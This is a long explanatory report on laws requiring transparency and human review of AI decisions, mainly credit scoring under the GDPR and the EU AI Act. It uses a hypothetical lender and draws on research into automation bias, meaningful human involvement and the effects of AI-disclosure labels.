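# Transparency and human oversight rules for AI decisions: how they are meant to work and how people respond

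## What disclosure and human review are meant to do

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. These count as AI decisions even when the system only recommends an outcome and a person makes the final decision. Laws on AI decisions use two tools, transparency requirements and human oversight. Transparency requirements make organisations disclose information about the system or a particular decision. Human oversight enables a person to check and correct the system, overturn its decisions or stop it.

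Neither disclosure nor human review makes a model more accurate, so any benefit depends on what people do when they are notified or asked to review a decision.

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications, and a model recommends granting or refusing each one. The company that built the model is the provider, and the lender, which uses it, is the deployer. Each applicant is a person affected. A loan officer who checks the model's recommendations and may change them is a reviewer, and a decision against a recommendation is an override. The model wrongly recommends refusing some people who would have repaid and lending to some who will default.

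### Who receives the information

The lender can disclose things to four audiences, each with different powers.

| Recipient | What the lender might give | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A notice that a model took part, or an explanation of the refusal | Correct a wrong fact, ask for a review, apply elsewhere |
| Reviewer | The application file, the model's score and how certain it is | Override the recommendation |
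| Regulator | Test results, error rates by group, records of past decisions | Investigate, order changes |
| Public | An entry in a register, yearly refusal figures | Complain, campaign, choose another lender |

Disclosure to one audience does not replace disclosure to another. A refused applicant cannot tell whether the model turns down women more often than men with the same finances, because that pattern shows only across thousands of files. A regulator with a table of error rates cannot tell that the lender has one applicant's salary wrong. If a rule requires "transparency" without saying to whom, the lender can choose the audience least likely to object.

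### When the person acts

The lender could require an officer to approve every recommendation before it takes effect, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". At three minutes a file, 10,000 files take 500 hours, so the lender has a constant incentive to shorten the reviews. It could instead have a supervisor monitor the running system and step in when something looks wrong, such as refusals in one district doubling overnight. A third option is for an officer to reopen a file only when a refused applicant asks. Review on request costs far less, but it reaches only people who know they can ask, so any weakness in the notice that tells them also weakens the review.

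The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output does any harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two slower kinds. In systemic oversight, developers monitor aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. For discrimination, at least, a lender needs these slower kinds, because a loan officer who reads one file at a time is as badly placed to see a pattern as an applicant who sees only their own.

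### What has to happen for a disclosure to work

Much of the thinking about disclosure predates AI. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle" in which a law makes an organisation release new information, users take it in and act on it, and the organisation notices their actions and responds. For disclosure to work after a loan refusal, the lender must give the notice, the applicant must notice it, understand it and act on it, and the action must change something.

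Losses multiply along such a chain. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the lender wrongly refuses 300 applicants. Its notice reaches 270 of them, 90 read it properly, 60 understand it, 15 ask for a review, and officers reverse 10 of the refusals. The other 290 mistakes stand, even though no single step loses everyone. Most of the loss occurs because two thirds of those who get the notice never read it properly and three quarters of those who understand it never ask for a review. Delivering the notice to everyone would correct about one more refusal, while doubling the share who ask for a review would correct ten more. If officers upheld every refusal, better notices would not correct any.

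Fung and colleagues also distinguish a disclosure rule that has effects from one that is effective, meaning it achieves its purpose. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease, which was the purpose of the law. Similarly, loan applicants might respond to an explanation in ways that don't correct the lender's errors.

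Much disclosed information goes unused. On this account, people act on information when it helps with something they already want, arrives when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. Los Angeles restaurants must post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that customers shifted towards restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Some American states required hospitals to disclose medical errors, but most patients ignored the reports and went on asking their doctors and relatives. Labels on hazardous substances at work also changed little, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to. A loan refusal looks more like the hospital and workplace cases than the restaurant one, because it comes rarely, often at a bad moment, and the applicant may have nowhere else to borrow.

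### What has to happen for a review to work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power (a real ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do), self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive) and fitting intentions (actually wanting to reduce the risk). For review to correct an error at the lender, the officer must see the relevant facts, detect the error, have the authority and time to override the system, and then choose correctly.

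One broken link is enough, and EDPS describes cases in which different links gave way:

- In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They had the images and the authority, and still missed the error.
- Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.
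- Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice. Management set targets for volume, and many employees passed notices through without a proper look.

The remedies therefore differ. More authority would not have helped the radiologists, and a course on how the algorithm works would have done little for the Polish advisers. People who monitor a running system can also get bored. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

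Human review can also reduce errors but still leave many. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud and, if they did not reply, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person took part, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. These were real cases, not an experiment, so part of the difference may reflect which cases reached a reviewer. Even if review caused the whole difference, reviewers still let through many false accusations.

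Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person and the system to perform better together than either could alone, so the person must leave good recommendations alone as well as change bad ones. A loan officer can therefore have a high catch rate (the share of wrong outputs corrected) and still do damage through a high false override rate (the share of correct outputs wrongly changed).

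### Deterrence

A disclosure rule may change what an organisation does before anyone reads the disclosure. Fung and colleagues found that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases came out. Food companies launched healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers guessed how customers, neighbours or investors would react and acted in advance. Similarly, if our lender expects a regulator to compare refusal rates between groups, it has a reason to test the model for such gaps before launch. A study that counted only the readers of the published figures would miss this benefit.

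The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, since firms under public pressure might have changed anyway. Expecting scrutiny can also lead firms to make changes that only improve appearances. Some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others merely changed how they estimated their releases. A register entry also does little to deter a lender that expects nobody to look at it, or expects no consequences if somebody does.

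Human oversight also gives the law a person to hold liable. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together?* that liability both compensates victims and deters bad conduct. An AI system can neither pay compensation nor be deterred by the prospect of paying it.

Human review, however, can make organisations less careful about the algorithms they adopt. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argued that unfounded faith in oversight gives governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and lets vendors and policymakers escape some of the accountability for harm. The EDPS similarly worries that organisations will skimp on testing because they count on reviewers to catch the remaining errors. A manager at the lender who would never launch a faulty model on its own might well launch it if an officer reviewed its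 decisions.

### Aims that come apart

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved in automated decisions, including correcting mistakes, providing a fallback when the system breaks down, slowing the process, and preserving jobs. For decisions about individuals, the five main aims are fewer errors, less discrimination, respect for the person affected, public acceptance, and having someone to hold responsible.

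A disclosure or review rule can serve one aim and fail another. A rule that reduces errors, for example, may not reduce discrimination, because a model can predict accurately from past data and still reproduce a bias that society wants to remove. An officer told to improve accuracy may therefore have to treat the same file differently from an officer told to counter bias.

Human review is also meant to show respect for the person. Corrêa and colleagues stress that a human decision-maker can take account of circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. A loan officer might learn, for example, that an applicant missed payments only during cancer treatment. But generous exceptions make decisions less consistent, and if officers listen more readily to some kinds of applicant than to others, the exceptions themselves become a source of discrimination.

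Acceptance is the aim that disclosure and human review can most easily achieve for bad reasons. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person's presence could make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons that person gives are inaccurate. For example, applicants who get a courteous call from a loan officer may think better of the lender even if its error rate hasn't changed.

A rule that assigns responsibility to a person can provide someone to blame without improving anything. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put the ship's error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

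Lawmakers therefore have to decide what a rule is for before asking whether it works. If the aim is to reduce errors, they have to count errors and can't rely on a survey of applicants' satisfaction instead.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers bring two opposite habits to the job. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

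Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the others had only their instruments. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was 94%. So warning people that a system makes mistakes may do little by itself. The aid was still worth having, since students with it got about 89 of 100 events right, compared with 84 for those without it.

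The result can be overreliance, in which a person follows a system when it is wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), overreliance is typically unintentional, and researchers have long paired it with the opposite failure, underreliance, in which people ignore a system that would have helped.

It is unclear how far the student results carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online crowd workers with little stake in the answer. This is a reason to discount the larger effects from crowd workers, but the radiologist results show that experts can have automation bias too. The *International AI Safety Report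 2026* (2026) also cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

Algorithm aversion means avoiding a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The idea comes from research on forecasting. By 1954, Paul Meehl had shown from 20 studies that statistical formulas outperformed human judges, but people often declined to use the formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that seeing a model make mistakes is one cause. Their participants forecast, for example, how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in all five studies, yet people who had seen its forecasts and errors chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing a human make larger errors did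 not put participants off the human in the same way.

Later work suggests that the aversion is conditional. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. A loan application can meet the first condition but not the second, because applicants may well accept that the model is better at the arithmetic and still want a person to look at their own case.

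## What the law requires

Two European Union (EU) laws set most of the duties on AI decisions in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, even where a person makes the final decision. Most of those duties start only in December 2027. Until then, a European lender's obligations depend heavily on whether its loan officers really take part in lending decisions.

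### Decisions a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody has invoked the right.

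There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

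Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require an organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information. The lender must disclose this around the time it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so that first notice can only be general. An applicant can use Article 15 after a refusal, when there is a particular result to explain.

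### When a score counts as a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

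The CJEU rejected that defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the agency had produced the score.

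According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the ruling depended heavily on that factual finding. The Court set no percentage above which a recipient "draws strongly" on a score, so a bank whose officers often lend to people with low scores could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. A lender that builds its own model and has its own staff check the results is in a different position, although the Court's concern about circumvention would apply there too. The Court did not ban credit scoring, since an agency can still rely on one of the three exceptions.

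### What an explanation has to contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

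The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because that explanation is neither concise nor intelligible. A general account of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough either, because it does not explain how the company used this person's data.

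The Court suggested that an explanation could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, the lender could tell an applicant that the model would have recommended the loan if her monthly income had been €2,600 instead of €2,300. The Court said this "could" be appropriate, so other forms remain open.

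A company can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision because of trade secrets. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's main duties apply to the uses it lists. Examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, so our lender's model counts as high-risk.

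In the Commission's text of the Act, which includes the 2026 changes, *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect that accuracy and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups. The article does not give applicants a right to this information.

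*Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
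- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The second item is unusual, since few laws name a psychological bias, but it is also weak. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the article does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, and awareness alone did not protect the students in Skitka's flight experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require mere awareness rather than regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They also argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects causes in the deployer's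 workplace. Enforcement will be difficult too because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias.

The workplace is the subject of *Article 26*, which sets the deployer's duties. The lender must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
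- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The "necessary support" that deployers must give to the people overseeing the system might cover both. But a deployer can organise its own resources as it chooses, so a lender that gives each officer 400 files a day has not clearly broken the rule.

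*Article 86* lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It does not entitle them to human review. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it still applies when an official signs off on the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated refusals.

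Article 50 requires disclosure only for certain uses of AI. The European Commission summarises these as direct interaction with an AI system, AI-generated content (which must be marked), emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published text. The article covers the lender's chatbot but not the model that scores applications behind the scenes. The duty to tell applicants about that model comes from Article 26. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

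### Which duties apply now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and pages written before that summer still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

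| AI Act duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50's machine-readable marks, for generators already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use on the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. This rewards buying early and avoiding major redesigns, including ones that would make the model easier to oversee.

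Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably lose for that reason.

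The amendment also softened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development instead. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be trained and competent.

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed, despite reports that it has been weakened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it in a separate bill. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Beyond Simplification*, objected that the bill would allow automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. Under the proposal, an organisation could have called automation "necessary" for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi campaigns against the bill, but the law firm Steptoe also expected it to change the EU's approach significantly.

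The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a non-binding negotiating draft circulated in February, appears to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two halves of the package as having "diverged sharply", with a provisional deal on the AI half reached in May. Organisations should apply the existing Article 22 and follow the bill's progress.

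### Rules outside the EU

Britain, Canada, California and Australia each define the decisions they cover differently, which changes what an organisation gains by adding a reviewer.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Inform the person; let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention | February 2026 |
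| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions that a federal system makes or supports | Publish an impact assessment; give notice and an explanation; have a person make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | 2019, revised since |
| California, privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Give notice before use and an explanation on request; offer an opt-out or, in some cases, a human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
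| Australia, Privacy Act amendments of 2024 | Decisions with significant effects that a program makes, or contributes to substantially and directly | Describe in the privacy policy the kinds of decisions and personal information involved | 10 December 2026 |

The British act lifted the general prohibition, so a London lender may now automate refusals without showing necessity or consent if it offers the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted. Canada's directive applies to federal bodies, not private lenders. In Australia, organisations must disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies but don't have to notify people individually, so a rejected applicant may not learn of the automation unless she reads the policy.

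Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed its start from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. Summaries of the 2024 law still circulate, so the current official text is a more reliable source for anyone with duties there.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if one click by an employee counted as human involvement, almost any organisation could avoid the article. In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the barristers' chambers Cloisters calls this a long-standing concern.

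European data protection authorities state in guidelines revised in 2018 that human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator has added that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation and not apply it routinely. California's regulations contain a similar definition, under which the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

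In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what the employees' review involved or what qualified them to do it, and it considered their part little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court also treated automatically generated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions, some eight months before the CJEU reached a similar result in SCHUFA.

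The Uber ruling suggests that an organisation chart with a "review team" on it proves little. Our lender would have to show who looked at a file, what they could see, how long they had, what they were competent to judge and whether they could override the score. Officers who see only a score and a "confirm" button fail the test because they cannot consider the relevant data. The outcome is less certain if they see the whole file but need a manager's permission for every override, because their authority is then doubtful, as it was for the advisers in Poland's employment service. An officer who reopens a file only after the refusal has gone out may satisfy the applicant's right to human intervention, but did not take part in the original decision.

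The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation. It is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a rate near zero might mean that officers approve everything unread, or that the model is good and they rightly agree with it. A very low rate is still legally risky after SCHUFA, because the CJEU inferred the score's decisive role from how rarely banks departed from it.

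These tests mostly examine whether the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to review a decision. The EDPS sets a higher standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, though it makes clear that it is not interpreting the law. The radiologists misled by wrong AI suggestions would easily pass the legal tests, but a court that examined only these conditions would not learn whether they improved on the AI's decisions.

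### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A rule that exempts decisions with human involvement gives an organisation a reason to have a reviewer even if the reviewer never corrects anything. If our lender cut each review from three minutes to ten seconds, total review time would fall from 500 hours to about 28. Unless someone examined those reviews closely, the lender would be treated as outside Article 22. It would then no longer need one of the three exceptions, or have to give applicants the special explanation of the logic or offer human intervention on request.

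An applicant whose refusal gets only a ten-second human review may be worse off than one refused by a fully automated system. If the lender openly automated its refusals and complied with Article 22, it would have to explain the refusal and let an officer reconsider it. With the brief review in place, it can reply that a human has already decided. That reply relies on the belief that a supervised system involves no automated decision-making, which the EDPS lists as a flawed assumption about oversight.

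The applicant would also find it hard to expose the arrangement, because she cannot see how long the officer spent on her file. The Uber drivers had to appeal to overturn a finding that the company's review was real. Other rules have similar loopholes. New York City's hiring law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, and Ben Green found the same weakness in his survey of oversight policies.

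Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by using a nominal reviewer if they define human involvement strictly, as California does. A strict definition helps only if a regulator can check what reviewers do, and it encourages box-ticking. For example, a lender worried about its override rate could tell officers to reverse a few recommendations each week, whatever the files contain. Britain now permits most automated decisions with safeguards, which gives companies less reason to pretend that a person made them, but people lose the general prohibition on such decisions.

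The other approach attaches duties to the use of the system, regardless of who signs the decision. Canada's directive covers systems that support an official's decision, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require our lender to tell applicants about its model whether or not an officer approves each result. Having a nominal reviewer will then no longer exempt the lender from giving notice or an explanation. It could still let the lender avoid the GDPR's right to human intervention, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not require anyone to reconsider the refusal.

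## Telling people that AI is involved

The simplest disclosure is a notice that AI is involved. It may cover a conversation with a machine, a decision that a model helped make, or a picture or text that AI produced. The hypothetical lender could need all three: a line at the top of its chatbot, a sentence about the scoring model in its application form, and a label on an AI-generated picture of a family in its advertising. For each notice, the lender has to decide when it appears, how it is worded, how prominent it is, and whether it offers people an option, such as asking for a loan officer.

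Most experiments concern chatbots and labelled content. Few concern notices about decisions, so some of the findings apply to loan applicants only by analogy.

### Whether people notice

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI-generated picture. Half of each group saw a line under the picture stating its source. The researchers then asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated.

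| Picture | Answered "yes" without a source line | Answered "yes" with a source line |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| AI-generated picture | 45.8% | 51.6% |

The label raised the share of correct answers about the AI picture by about six percentage points, to roughly 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. They answered from memory or guessed, so their answers don't show exactly how many saw the label.

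Even attentive readers can miss AI disclosures. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 40 people reading news. They were recruited on a research campus, and most were well informed about AI. Six said afterwards that they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session.

The label's prominence probably explains much of the variation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told participants outright that an AI model had written a message, and 94.6% believed it. TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes a test of video advertisements by the research company MediaScience, in which a label shown for the first three seconds raised awareness of AI by 28% and a continuous label raised it by 36%. Among respondents, 42% preferred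 an icon, but the icon raised awareness the least, so a lender that chooses its label by customer preference could end up with one that customers overlook.

None of these figures measures how many people read a notice about a decision. Applicants who find one in pages of loan terms may well give it less attention than paid study participants give a single article.

### When people can walk away

The most dramatic result comes from a field experiment on sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from a chatbot or a human worker. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says they were customers of a financial services company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a machine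 cut purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

The experiment recorded real purchases, and customers could act on the notice immediately by declining. But the calls were highly structured, and in 2019 few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

A recent experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found no such reaction. The researchers had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot or on anything else the researchers measured. The most likely reason for the difference is that the notice on the sales calls corrected a mistaken belief, while the banner told people what they already assumed.

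Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. But they stayed about as convinced that they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

### Whether labels weaken persuasion

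Gallegos and colleagues found a similar gap in politics. Each of their 1,601 American participants read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The researchers measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after participants read the message.

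The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support was 0.11 points higher among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96). The label may therefore have reduced the messages' effect a little, but it did not remove most of it. Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Older participants responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

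The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, so a label had a good chance of making a difference. But they described the AI as an expert, and a plainer label might have made people more suspicious. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, however, includes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The two results are compatible, because people can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion.

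Labels have some effect on whether people believe a factual claim, and the effect depends on the wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI did little to change how likely people said they were to share or like the post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that in Britain a label lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and had little other effect. A regulator worried about deception would therefore do better to require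 a warning that an image could mislead people than a statement about how it was made.

### What disclosure costs the discloser

People often think less of someone who admits to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that did or did not disclose AI use, and trust was lower after disclosure in every one. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

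Gentler wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss of trust, which occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Only exposure by somebody else reduced trust more than disclosure did. In a separate experiment with 547 participants, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty", both for text that AI had written entirely and for text it had helped with.

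Disclosing AI use may lower trust because using AI still looks abnormal. In Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 participants read a dismissal letter from a warehouse's managing director. Those who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT rated their trust in him at 2.38 on average, compared with 2.81 for the others. The difference was moderate (0.46 standard deviations), but the sample was small. Those participants also saw his way of working as less typical, and him as less committed and less authentic. If AI use lowers trust because it seems unusual, the effect should fade as AI use becomes routine.

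Programmers may no longer penalize disclosed AI use. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) surveyed professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code, and found no penalty when the note attached to a code change disclosed AI use. The result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found earlier in a population where only 41% had adopted AI. Even in that earlier study, reviewers who used AI themselves imposed almost no penalty.

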